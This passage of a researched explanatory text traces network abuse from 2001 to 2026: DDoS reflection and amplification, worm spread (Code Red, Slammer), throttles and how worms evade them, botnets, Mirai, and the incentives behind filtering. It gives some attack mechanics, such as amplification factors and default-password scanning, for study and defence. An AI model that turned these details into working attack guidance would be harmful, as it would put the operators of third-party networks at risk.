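Forged addresses also remained useful for an attack called reflection. The attacker sends a question to a public server and gives the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends its answer to the victim. This hides the attacker and turns any number of servers the attacker does not control into sources of a flood. The server resembles Hardy's compiler or the FTP servers that connected wherever a user told them to, because it uses its own right to send traffic but someone else chooses the destination.

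Reflection works best with services that use UDP, which, unlike TCP, has no opening handshake. If the reply is longer than the request, the server also amplifies the attack. In *Amplification Hell*, Rossow (2014) found 14 UDP protocols open to this abuse and measured the amplification factor of each, which is the number of bytes of data in the reply divided by the number in the request.

| Service | Ordinary purpose | Servers available to attackers | Average factor |
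|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | setting clocks | 1,451,000 | 556.9 |
| CharGen | testing connections | 89,000 | 358.8 |
| SSDP | finding nearby devices | 3,704,000 | 30.8 |
| DNS, open to anyone | looking up internet names | 7,782,000 | 28.7 |
| BitTorrent | sharing files | 5,066,635 | 3.8 |

NTP had the highest factor because of a debugging command that made a server list its recent clients. The command took 8 bytes, and the answer could fill 100 packets of 440 bytes each. An attacker with a modest line of 10 megabits a second could use it as follows:

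- Each question needs 8 bytes of data and 28 bytes of headers, which makes 36 bytes or 288 bits. The line can carry about 34,700 of them a second.
- The average answer contains 8 × 556.9, or about 4,455 bytes of data.
- The victim receives 34,700 × 4,455 bytes a second, which is about 1.24 gigabits a second, or 124 times what the attacker sends.

If the attacker used only the 10% of servers that sent the longest answers, whose average amplification factor was 4,670, the victim would receive about 10 gigabits a second.

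Server owners can limit how many questions they answer from each apparent sender, but Rossow thought this inadequate because an attacker can use so many servers. If an attacker spread the same 34,700 questions a second over 1,451,000 servers, each server would receive one every 42 seconds, which few owners would consider suspicious. Owners can also remove the risky command or stop answering strangers, as many DNS operators were doing.

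Rossow put his own servers on the internet as bait to watch attackers. He limited each service to 1 megabit a second and blocked traffic to a victim once he saw an attack begin, but admitted that he could not entirely avoid taking part in the attacks.

Source-address validation would stop these attacks at the first step, because a filter near the attacker would drop the forged queries. Filtering only some networks does less to limit the size of the attacks, because an attacker needs just one connection that lets forged packets out, and amplification makes even a slow connection dangerous.

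### Who pays for the repair

After the attacks of February 2000, the economist Hal Varian argued in the New York Times that incentives were part of the problem, and that liability should fall on whoever could best manage the risk. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, developed the point in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He suggested that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers from viruses, but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon.

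Suppose a university department has a server with a known flaw that would take $200 of a technician's time to repair. Over the next year, there is a one in ten chance that an intruder will use the server in a flood. The flood involves 200 machines and costs the target $1 million, or $5,000 for each machine. The department loses only $100, because its connection is slow for a few days.

If the department does nothing, its own expected loss is 0.1 × $100 = $10, and the target's is 0.1 × $5,000 = $500. The $200 repair would save $510 in all, but the department would pay the full price and save itself only $10. Let c be the cost of the repair, p the chance of misuse, h the harm to the owner and H the harm to others. The repair is worth making when c is less than p(h + H), but an owner who considers only their own losses will make it only when c is less than ph.

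If the department were liable for its $5,000 share, its expected loss would rise to $510, which is more than the repair would cost. But if victims traced and sued a responsible owner in only one case out of five, the expected loss would be $110 and the department would again do nothing.

The example overstates the benefit of a single repair. A flood from 199 machines does nearly as much harm as one from 200, and the attacker can replace the missing machine, as happened in Minnesota. Much of the benefit comes only when many owners act, so each has even less reason to go first.

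A provider deciding whether to filter forged addresses faces a similar choice. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), in *SAVing the Internet*, note that the operator bears the cost while the rest of the internet gets the benefits. Even if the provider filters, its own customers are still exposed to forged packets from every network that does not. The provider does benefit slightly, however. Baker and Savola (2004), in *Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks*, a later guide for networks with several connections, say that a network that filters protects itself as a side effect, and Ferguson and Senie pointed out that filters make attackers easier to trace.

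### How many networks filter

If incentives matter this much, many networks should still be letting forged packets out. The Spoofer project has tested this since 2005. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with false sender addresses to the project's servers, and any that arrive show that no filter stopped them. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) analysed the results in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*. On phones, at least, the local permission system does protect strangers from this abuse. Neither Android nor iOS lets an app forge addresses unless someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, so the researchers could not offer the test as a phone app.

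In the year to August 2019, 25.2 percent of the tested networks using IPv4, the older form of internet address, had at least one block of addresses without a filter. (A network here means an autonomous system, a part of the internet run by a single operator.) For IPv6, the newer form, the share was 32.1 percent. Some of the protection was a side effect of home routers. Most of them replace the sender address on every outgoing packet with their own so that several devices can share one connection, and this usually removes a forged address too. Even so, 6.4 percent of the address blocks that volunteers tested from behind such routers let forged packets through.

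The researchers found no general improvement since 2006. Among tests that did not pass through an address-replacing router, the share of unfiltered address blocks fell from 18.3 to 14.9 percent, but the share of networks with at least one such block rose from 20.4 to 30.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the 2006 figures come from a single week after a technology news site had publicised the project, and volunteers may care more about security than most people. More tests per network also make finding a gap more likely. Small changes are therefore hard to measure, but a large shift towards universal filtering would probably have shown up.

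The incentive argument does not explain well why networks often lack a filter that would protect them. This filter blocks packets that arrive from outside with a sender address from inside, which an attacker may forge to impersonate a trusted machine. Self-interest should make the filter common, but 67.0 percent of tested networks using the older addresses had at least one block without it. A 2017 survey of 84 operators, which Luckie and colleagues cite, found that many lacked the knowledge or time to maintain filters. Better incentives might lead operators to find the time, but would not make the work easier.

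### Notices, pledges and contracts

Between 2016 and 2018, the Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed its test. Operators rarely replied, and the rate of repairs did not fall when the emails stopped. Public pressure seemed to work better. In April 2018 the project began posting monthly lists of failing networks to operators' regional mailing lists, and the repairs it detected rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month.

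Some of that rise may reflect wider testing. In Brazil, the number of networks found letting out forged packets grew from 67 in the year before the lists began to 168 in the year after. But the share that then fixed the problem also rose, from 21 to 31 percent in Brazil and from 16 to 24 percent in the United States. Brazil was also running a national training programme for operators, so the lists cannot account for all of the improvement there. Overall, the project confirmed repairs in 352 blocks of 256 addresses and found 4,480 with no sign of repair.

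Pledges by network operators achieved less. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, runs a scheme called MANRS in which operators commit to good practice. By August 2019, 159 of the scheme's 205 members had promised to filter forged addresses. Only 11 of 99 networks failed tests that members had probably run themselves to show compliance. But in tests from behind address-replacing routers, which visitors were more likely to have run, 25 percent of 108 member networks failed, compared with 22 percent of networks in general.

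Grants with weak conditions had no visible effect either. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to cover forged packets in their plans and to run the Spoofer test. Of the 22 awards that Luckie and colleagues examined, only four went to institutions that ran the test between the call for proposals and the deadline. Three recipients still lacked filters in 2019, whereas none of ten universities with unrelated grants showed evidence of forging. The sample is small and the grants only encouraged filtering, so these results are weak evidence of what a firm requirement would do.

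Contracts can make filtering mandatory. The card industry's security standard, which applies to businesses that handle card payments, already requires inbound filtering, which protects the business's own network. The high failure rate for inbound filtering suggests that a written requirement does not guarantee a working filter, although many of the tested networks may not handle card payments. In 2019 the US government did not yet require outbound filtering from the providers it hired. Luckie and colleagues thought it should, because a similar order had led government websites to encrypt their connections.

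Legal duties were also weak. US communications rules may already have required providers to disclose whether they filter, but Luckie and colleagues saw little enforcement. A victim who sued would have to prove which network had sent the packets, which forged addresses make difficult. American law also generally presumes that networks are not responsible for traffic they only carry.

Luckie and colleagues concluded that the remaining networks would probably start filtering only if equipment makers switched the check on by default. Operators would then have to act to let forged packets out, and those who did nothing would help protect strangers. The old worry about dropping legitimate traffic still applies to networks with several connections. For some other networks, the researchers found that a provider could automatically check the return route without dropping any legitimate packets.

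## Fast worms, botnets and limits on sending, 2001 to 2012

Filtering out forged addresses does not stop a worm, because a worm can spread using the true address of each machine it infects. Two worms, one in 2001 and one in 2003, spread this way on a scale the internet had not seen before, and the second spread too fast for anyone to react. Over the following decade, researchers, Microsoft, other companies and internet providers tried other ways to limit what a compromised machine could send.

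### Code Red

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, more than three weeks before the main outbreak. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the worm's spread by monitoring a large block of internet addresses for requests to machines that did not exist. Ordinary users seldom send such requests, but Code Red sent many because it chose its targets at random.

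The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because a programming error made every infected machine try the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Each infected machine tried about 11 addresses a second, and at its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It mainly hit home users and small businesses. It infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch.

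Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the growth with the logistic equation, which also describes some epidemics. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect in an hour at the start. Then

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The growth rate is proportional to a because every infected machine searches for more. It is also proportional to 1 − a because, as the worm spreads, more of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. If T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected, the solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))). Early on, growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K.

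Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the requests that one organisation received and got K = 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes. A later paper on Slammer, the second worm, gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. At either rate, administrators had some hours to act.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. By then K had fallen to about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown still counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, which suggests a smaller improvement.

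### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Again, Microsoft had already released a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

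*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a fuller account by the same team, explains why Slammer spread so fast. Code Red had to open a TCP connection to each address and wait for a reply, and most addresses never replied. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte UDP packet, and UDP needs no handshake, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average, and the fastest one the researchers saw sent 26,000. Like the Morris worm, Slammer did not need administrator rights.

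The team counted about 75,000 infected machines, a minimum. If the worm started from one machine and nothing slowed it, the time it needed to reach that number is easy to work out:

- The number of doublings is log₂ 75,000, or about 16.2.
- At 8.5 seconds each, they take about 138 seconds, or 2 minutes 18 seconds.

On the same assumptions, about 130 machines would have been infected after one minute, too few for most people to notice, and about 18,000 after two. In reality, growth slowed after about three minutes, when infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets a second and had filled many of the lines they shared.

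Slammer spread too fast for people to respond in time. Many sites blocked the worm's packets within an hour, which relieved their overloaded lines, but Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The sites were also lucky that it used port 1434, which little important traffic needed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned that if a worm used the port for web pages or for looking up internet names, blocking that port might do more harm than the worm.

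### A throttle on new connections

If people cannot react in time, the sending machine might respond automatically. *Throttling Viruses*, written by Williamson at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in 2002, proposed a way to do this. Williamson had noticed that an uninfected machine mostly connects to the same few machines, while a worm contacts as many different ones as it can. His "throttle" therefore slows connections to new destinations without slowing others.

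Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built it into the Linux kernel. It keeps a list of up to five recent destinations and handles each request for a connection as follows:

1. If the destination is on the list, the request goes out at once.
2. If the destination is new and the list has room, the throttle adds it and sends the request.
3. If the list is full, the request joins a queue.
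4. Once a second, the throttle sends the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

A legitimate program that makes a few too many connections is delayed only briefly, but a fast worm fills the queue and loses network access.

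The researchers tested the throttle on an isolated network against their own worm, whose speed they could set, and against Nimda, a September 2001 worm that spread through email, infected websites and other routes. They also tested a UDP version of the throttle against Slammer.

| Program | New connections tried per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
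| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

In a second experiment, they released Nimda among 16 vulnerable machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it down but did cut the traffic it produced. With throttles on three quarters, about half of the machines were infected after 20 minutes, and some were still uninfected after 70. Nimda could not spread at all when every machine had a throttle.

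A throttle does not protect the machine it runs on from infection, so Anderson's incentive argument applies to throttles too. The Nimda experiment suggests that throttles would have achieved little if only a few public-spirited owners had installed them.

### How a worm gets under the limit

A worm can also slow down. If it tries r new machines a second, the queue grows by about r − 1 requests a second and fills after 100 / (r − 1) seconds. At 20 a second the queue fills in 5.3 seconds, close to the measured time. At two a second it takes 100 seconds to fill, and the worm reaches about 100 machines before the throttle blocks it. At one a second the queue never fills.

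A worm that picks addresses at random spreads very slowly at such a low speed. Slammer's 75,000 victims were scattered among 4.3 billion possible addresses, or one in about 57,000. At one attempt a second, an infected machine would need about 16 hours to find its next victim.

A worm with a good list of targets avoids this problem. Staniford and colleagues had already described a worm whose author collects 10,000 to 50,000 likely addresses beforehand. Each time the worm infects a machine, it gives the new copy half of its remaining list. Suppose one address in ten on the list is vulnerable and every copy tries one address a second, as the throttle allows. Then K is 0.1 a second, and the number of infected machines doubles about every seven seconds, slightly faster than Slammer, until the list runs out. Other worms can find targets on the machines they infect, as the Morris worm did when it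 read lists of trusted hosts. Jung, Milito and Paxson pointed out in *On the Adaptive Real-Time Detection of Fast-Propagating Network Worms* (2006) that these worms can spread very quickly even when each copy tries addresses at a low rate.

Setting a lower limit would catch more worms but also more innocent programs. Twycross and Williamson had no complaints from the colleagues who tried the throttle, but *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) predicted trouble with web pages that load ten or more images from different servers. It also predicted that mail servers would overflow the throttle's queue and be cut off. Jung and colleagues later examined traffic inside one organisation. Over ten minutes, more than 99.5 percent of its machines contacted fewer than 60 others, well below the throttle's limit. But the contacts came in bursts, and about 40 percent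 of the gaps between new contacts were shorter than a second.

Schechter and colleagues proposed counting failed connection attempts as well. A worm that guesses addresses rarely gets an answer, while a browser usually does. Their detector keeps a score for each machine that starts at 1, rises with each failed first contact, falls with each successful one and never drops below 1. Suppose 70 percent of a healthy machine's first contacts succeed, but 10 percent of a worm's. A failure is then three times as likely from a worm (0.9 / 0.3), so it triples the score, and a success divides the score by seven. If the alarm is set at 990, which corresponds to catching 99 percent of worms and wrongly flagging about one healthy machine in a thousand, seven failures in a row trigger it.

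Counting failed connections catches slower worms than the throttle can, but a worm with an accurate target list evades this method too, because most of its connections succeed. Jung and colleagues combined the failure count with a measure of speed, and accepted that a machine infected with a slow enough worm would look just like a healthy one. A defender would have to inspect the contents of packets to find such a worm.

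### Windows XP and the raw socket dispute

Hewlett-Packard's throttle was a research program. Microsoft could put limits on hundreds of millions of computers at once, but at first it saw no need to. The argument began in 2001 over the inclusion of raw sockets in Windows XP, due that October. Raw sockets let a program write a packet's headers itself, including the sender's address. According to eWeek's *Windows XP*, the independent software developer Steve Gibson had campaigned against the feature since July.

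Gibson had suffered denial-of-service attacks. *Socket man*, an article on Linux.com, explains that he could trace the attacks and filter them out because the Windows machines that attacked him could not forge their addresses. He expected Windows XP to make such forgery possible. The danger was greater because people commonly used Windows XP at home with full administrator rights, which a malicious program would inherit.

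Microsoft's *Hostile Code, not the Windows XP Socket Implementation* replied that Linux, Unix, Mac OS X and earlier versions of Windows already had raw sockets, without the surge in attacks that Gibson feared. An attacker who could install a program on someone's computer could also install a driver that forged addresses. Microsoft thought the important thing was to keep hostile code from running at all.

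Three years later Microsoft restricted raw sockets anyway, in a large free update called Windows XP Service Pack 2. Programs could no longer use them to send TCP data, or UDP packets with a sender address that did not belong to the machine (Andersen and Abella, 2004). The stated purpose was to limit floods and forged packets. Moore, Paxson and colleagues had noted that a TCP worm as fast as Slammer would have to build its own raw packets, so the change also hindered such worms.

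Very few Windows programs used raw sockets, as Andersen and Abella acknowledged, so Microsoft could remove most of the feature without troubling ordinary users. But Heise's *Flaws in SP2 security features, part II* reported that programs could easily get round the restriction. A notice to users of Nmap, a tool that administrators use to scan networks, described how to do so by stopping a certain Windows service. Microsoft closed this loophole in April 2005, in a security update that users could refuse only by leaving serious flaws unrepaired. Like source-address validation, the restriction did not stop floods from true addresses.

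Service Pack 2 also limited half-open connections, in which a machine has sent the opening request but not yet received a reply. A worm that tries random addresses soon has hundreds of these, while a program that connects to working servers has few at any time. Windows allowed ten, queued further attempts and released them at a fixed rate. The limit would not have slowed Slammer, which used UDP, and it would have had little effect on a worm with a list of live machines, because few of its connections would have been waiting for a reply.

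The limit on half-open connections affected some legitimate programs. 10-Strike's *System Limitations on Accessing Remote TCP/IP Ports*, a help page from a maker of network tools, warned that the limit could stop its monitoring program from reaching other machines. Some users altered the Windows file that contained the limit, and a malicious program with administrator rights could do the same. Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009) shows that from Vista's second service pack the limit was off unless an administrator turned it on. SpeedGuide, a website about network settings, said Microsoft made the change for compatibility with applications. Microsoft kept the restrictions on raw sockets and lists them for Windows 7 as well.

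### Company firewalls and the open web port

A company can set stricter limits than Microsoft could, because it knows what its machines are for. A database server that only answers the company's own staff does not need to send packets to the internet. A firewall rule blocking those packets would have kept Slammer from spreading outside the company. The company would have benefited too, since most of the disruption Slammer caused came from infected machines overloading their own site's connection or crashing its equipment.

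Such rules also interfere with botnets, which are groups of compromised machines directed by one operator. The operator needs a way to send them orders, and many early operators used Internet Relay Chat, an old system of public chat rooms. The infected machines joined a channel and waited for instructions. Few companies needed chat for their work, so a firewall could block its usual ports with little disruption.

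Every company needed the web, however. In 2007 Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks analysed BlackEnergy, a program for flooding websites, and found that machines running it fetched their commands from a web server. A firewall that checks only addresses and ports cannot distinguish these requests from an employee opening a web page. If the operator encrypts the traffic, a firewall cannot read the commands without first decrypting them.

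A company could still block the operator's server once someone had identified it. In 2009 Nazario found a botnet that took its instructions from posts on a Twitter account. This is an indirect path, a route to the outside through a permitted service. Twitter could close the account, but a company could block the path only by blocking Twitter for everyone.

### Spam and port 25

Botnet operators made much of their money from spam, which was unusually easy for home internet providers to distinguish from normal mail by how it was sent. Mail servers pass messages to one another on port 25. A home user normally sends outgoing mail through a provider's server, but an infected home computer connects directly to the mail servers of thousands of recipients.

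In *Attack of Comcast's Internet zombies* (2004), McCullagh of the news site CNET reported that customers of Comcast, a large American provider, sent about 800 million messages a day. Only about 100 million went through the company's own mail servers, and nearly all the rest was spam from infected machines. Comcast began blocking port 25 for customers who appeared to be sending spam. Other providers blocked the port for all home customers and made exceptions on request. People who used another company's mail service could send through port 587, where the server requires a password.

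Blocking port 25 works because home computers rarely need to contact strangers' mail servers. The filters against Slammer and the restrictions on raw sockets also targeted traffic that ordinary users rarely need to send, while the throttle relied on attack traffic being faster than normal use. These limits don't help when a botnet operator can make traffic resemble normal use in both kind and speed, for example by having the bots fetch their orders from a website. Spammers adapted similarly by stealing passwords and sending through their victims' own mail accounts, although the mail server's owner could then count the messages and suspend the account.

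### Quarantine by the provider

An infected machine that cannot send spam can still take part in floods. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*, by three Comcast engineers (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), describes how a provider might respond. The internet's standards body published it as RFC 6561. The provider detects the infection, for instance from complaints or from contact with a known command server, then tells the customer and helps with the repair.

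Customers may ignore an email or mistake it for a scam. A provider can instead put them in a "walled garden", where the browser shows a warning and reaches only a few sites, such as those that offer repair tools. A milder version lets most traffic through. The engineers were cautious about the strict version because the same connection may carry emergency calls or data from a medical device. The provider also often cannot tell which device in a home is infected, since they all share one address. Some devices have no screen to show a warning.

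Providers that quarantine infected machines get more support calls and may lose customers. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010), a study for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), treated an address that sent spam to a trap as a sign of an infected machine. About half of the infected machines worldwide were in the networks of 50 providers, most of them large and well known, which suggests that action by a few providers could make a difference. Providers of similar size differed greatly in how many infected machines they had, so a provider's own policies probably matter.

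Spam is an imperfect measure of infection because it understates infections at providers that block port 25 and overstates them at providers that often give customers new addresses. Moore, Shannon and Brown had found with Code Red that counts of addresses become unreliable after about 24 hours. Neither problem is likely to fully explain such a strong concentration. A regulator would find it far easier to persuade 50 companies than millions of computer owners.

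### Police commands to infected machines

A botnet's operator controls the infected machines through a small number of command servers. In November 2008 two networks cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the command servers of several large spam botnets, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost at once. The machines were still infected, so spam recovered over the following months as the operators found new hosts for their servers.

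In April 2011 the US Justice Department and the FBI acted against Coreflood, a botnet of about two million machines that stole banking passwords. A federal court in Connecticut let them seize its command servers and replace them with their own. When an infected machine in the United States requested instructions, the new server sent a command that stopped the malicious program. The program stayed on the machine and started again whenever the computer was restarted, so the server had to repeat the command. Within about ten days, the daily number of requests from American machines fell from almost 800,000 to about 100,000. The FBI removed the program only where owners had agreed in writing.

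Authorities carried out later operations without waiting for the owners' consent. Since December 2016 a federal rule has let one judge authorise searches of hacked computers in many districts. In August 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 machines, and made the machines download a program that removed the malware. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, spying software that it linked to the Chinese government, from about 4,200 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a built-in command that made PlugX delete itself, and the FBI tested the command before sending it.

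This approach works without telling attack traffic from normal traffic, but it requires control of the servers that the infected machines take commands from. A botnet that accepts only commands signed with its operator's secret key would reject those sent by the police. Deleting a program also leaves open whatever flaw or stolen password let it in. And the police run commands on computers without asking the owners, who may be harmed if something goes wrong, so the courts have allowed the police only to stop or remove particular programs. In the PlugX case, the FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

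## Network permissions on phones, in browsers and on household devices, 2008 to 2026

Police and internet providers usually act after someone has taken over a machine. Permission systems on phones, in web browsers and on some household devices cover network access, so they could in principle stop an attack on other machines before it begins. But many of these systems let nearly every program use the network, and the stricter ones work only where an attacker cannot bypass the software that enforces them.

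### Android's INTERNET permission

Google's Android, which first went on sale in 2008, runs each app under its own Linux user account, so one app cannot read another's private files. An app that needs the network has to declare a permission called INTERNET, and the kernel refuses to create an internet socket for an app without it. The access matrix on a phone therefore has a single network column that covers every machine on the internet.

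Early versions of Android listed the INTERNET permission on a screen that users had to accept before installing an app. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, the system has granted it automatically, and users cannot revoke it. Google classes it as a "normal" permission, which its Android Developers guide *Permissions on Android* defines as presenting "very little risk to the user's privacy and the operation of other apps". That definition does not cover risks to people other than the phone's user. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*, a chapter of a programming handbook, calls INTERNET the biggest exception to the rule that normal permissions have little effect on the user, and explains that Google made it normal because so many apps request it.

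Google also had a reason not to ask users to approve network access. According to Android's source documentation, as copied by AICP, a modified version of Android, users often choose badly when a prompt comes at the wrong time or without enough context, so designers should avoid prompts where they can. If almost every app asked for network access, most people would soon approve it without reading. A patch in Hack Liberty's code repository moves the INTERNET permission to the "dangerous" level, which requires the user's approval. A cautious user can then keep a calculator or torch app offline, where it cannot attack other machines. But a weather app needs the network, and approving its access also lets it contact any machine other than the weather service.

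A permission prompt could help users protect strangers only if it showed where the traffic was going, how much there was, what it was for and whether the recipient wanted it. The phone can identify the destination and count the requests, but it cannot determine their purpose or whether the recipient wants them. Many apps also contact dozens of servers, and few users could judge whether a music player has a good reason to contact an unfamiliar one.

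In August 2017, security companies found a botnet of Android phones called WireX. Its operators had put about 300 apps, including media players and ringtones, in Google's app store. At least 70,000 phones flooded websites with what looked like ordinary web requests, and the apps needed only the INTERNET permission to send them. Google removed the apps from the store and from people's phones, so its control of the store did more to protect the websites than the permission system did.

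### What a web page may send

A web page can contain a program, usually in JavaScript, which the browser runs without the user installing anything. Browsers restrict such programs with the same-origin policy, which Netscape introduced in 1995. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, such as https, shop.example and 443. A program on a page from one origin may not read data from another. Without this rule, any page could read the user's email, because the browser automatically attaches login details to requests for the mail site.

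The same-origin policy in browsers restricts reading data from other sites much more than sending requests to them. A page can load an image from any server on the web, and a script on the page can repeat the request thousands of times. The browser hides the replies from the script, which protects the user's email, but an attacker can flood a server without reading the replies.

*Puppetnets* (Lam, Antonatos and colleagues, 2006) measured how much damage this could do. The paper argued that web security protected browsers from servers and servers from browsers but did not protect third parties from attack. In the attack it describes, a popular page contains a hidden frame whose program keeps requesting non-existent pages from the target. The attacker does not need a flaw in the browser. Browsers of the time opened at most two connections to a server at once, but the program could avoid this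 limit by using several names for the same server.

The size of the flood depends on how many people have the page open. Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives this number as N = λT, where λ is the rate at which visitors arrive and T is the average time they keep the page open. Lam and colleagues tracked the browsers of about 20 people and found an average of 74 minutes, because many left windows open for hours. A site with 20,000 visits spread evenly over a day receives about 13.9 a minute, so about 1,030 browsers have it open at any time. The researchers estimated from laboratory measurements that 1,000 browsers could send a target between 500 megabits and 1 gigabit a second. They thought any of the 100 most popular sites could direct more than 100,000 browsers.

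Browsers could also spread a worm between web servers. In a simulation with as many vulnerable servers as Code Red had, a worm that searched for victims only through visitors' browsers spread about as fast as one that searched from the infected servers. Microsoft's limit on half-open connections did help, holding browsers on Windows XP to about 60 addresses a minute, compared with 600 on Linux. However, the researchers found that reloading the hidden frame partly reset the limit.

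Lam and colleagues considered limiting how many items a page may request from other sites. A limit that broke almost no websites reduced the attack traffic only to about a third of its original level. Cutting the traffic tenfold would have broken about one site in a thousand, and cutting it a hundredfold would have affected more than a tenth of all pages. Legitimate pages load so much from other sites that a limit tight enough to stop attacks would also block normal use, as with the throttle on new connections.

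*China's Great Cannon* (2015), by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes a large attack of this kind in March 2015. The attack flooded servers rented by GreatFire, an organisation that helps people get round Chinese censorship, and then two of GreatFire's pages on the software-sharing site GitHub. The Great Cannon, a system in the same place on the network as China's censorship equipment, intercepted requests from outside China to the search company Baidu. According to SecurityWeek, the requests were for scripts that other websites used for advertising and visitor statistics. In about 2 percent of cases, the system dropped the request and sent back a malicious script that made the visitor's browser join the flood.

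These visitors had not opened a malicious page, and Baidu denied that anyone had compromised its servers. The Great Cannon could replace the scripts because they travelled unencrypted. Encryption now protects most web traffic from such tampering, but it does not help when the website itself sends the hostile program. An attack can also continue after the user leaves the site. MarioNet, a system presented by Papadopoulos (2019), uses browsers' background features to keep control of them.

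### Asking the target for consent

Under Lam and colleagues' most effective defence, a server would tell each browser which further requests it would accept, and the browser would block the rest. If every browser did this, and the target server refused all further requests from untrusted pages, a flood from 1,000 browsers would shrink to between 3 and 47 kilobits a second, because each browser could send only one unwanted request.

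Browser makers adopted a different form of consent, called Cross-Origin Resource Sharing or CORS, which became a formal web standard in 2014. Its main purpose is to let a server relax the same-origin policy by naming other sites that may read its replies. It also includes a preflight check for unusual requests. Suppose a page from shop.example tries to delete a record on a server called data.example:

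1. The browser holds back the deletion and sends data.example a short enquiry that gives the page's origin and the type of request.
2. The server replies with the origins and types of request it accepts.
3. If the reply covers this request, the browser sends the deletion. Otherwise the deletion never leaves the browser.

The preflight lets the target's owner refuse a request before it arrives, which the access matrix on a stranger's machine cannot do. However, browsers skip it for requests that pages could make before CORS, such as loading an image or submitting a simple form, because requiring consent for those would have broken much of the existing web. The Great Cannon's flood would therefore need no preflight today. Even a server that refuses a request still has to receive and answer the preflight, so CORS protects servers from unwanted commands much better than from floods.

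Browsers apply a stricter rule to video calls, which usually use UDP. Before sending video to another machine, the browser must send it a test message and receive a valid reply. The browser repeats the test during the call and stops sending video if 30 seconds pass without a valid reply. This limits floods, because a machine that has not accepted the call will not send one.

A page can also send requests to the user's own printer or router. A firewall cannot block these requests because the browser is already inside the home network. Google first planned a preflight for this too, but many household devices would have needed new software to answer it. In October 2025, Chrome instead began showing the user a permission prompt when a public website tries to reach a local device. This prompt makes more sense than a general one about internet access, because few websites have any reason to contact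 a printer and the person answering often owns it.

All these checks work because the page's program cannot open a socket itself. It has to ask the browser, which adds the page's true origin and can refuse. An ordinary program on a computer opens its own socket, so it can skip the preflight or give a false origin, and the target cannot detect this. An operating system could in principle require the target's consent for every connection, but an intruder with administrator rights could remove the check, and the target would still receive traffic from machines without the check. Browser rules avoid the problem of machines without the check fairly well, because a few companies make nearly all browsers and can update them.

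### Mirai

Many household cameras, video recorders and routers run a small version of Linux, and anyone who logs in can often act as administrator and send any packet. In August 2016, a program called Mirai began taking over such devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed its spread from its published code, attack records and traffic to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

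A device infected with Mirai tried random addresses, looking for others that accepted logins through Telnet, an old service for giving commands to a remote machine. When one answered, the infected device tried ten user names and passwords picked at random from a list of 62, most of them factory settings such as "admin" or "123456". If one worked, it reported the address to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The new copy shut down the login service to keep other malware out. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could soon be infected again if it kept its factory password.

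Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and usually controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 in autumn 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after someone added a way to exploit a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service as a result, repaired its routers quickly through automatic updates.

From late September 2016 to the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks. These were the most common types:

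| Attack | Number | What the devices sent |
|---|---|---|
| UDP flood, two versions | 4,982 | as many UDP packets as possible |
| HTTP flood | 2,736 | requests for web pages |
| ACK flood | 2,173 | packets that appear to belong to an open TCP connection |
| SYN flood | 1,935 | requests to open a TCP connection |
| GRE flood, two versions | 1,312 | packets wrapped for a private tunnel between networks |

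Only 2.8 percent of the attacks used amplification, the kind that source-address validation can stop. With so many devices, the operators seldom needed it.

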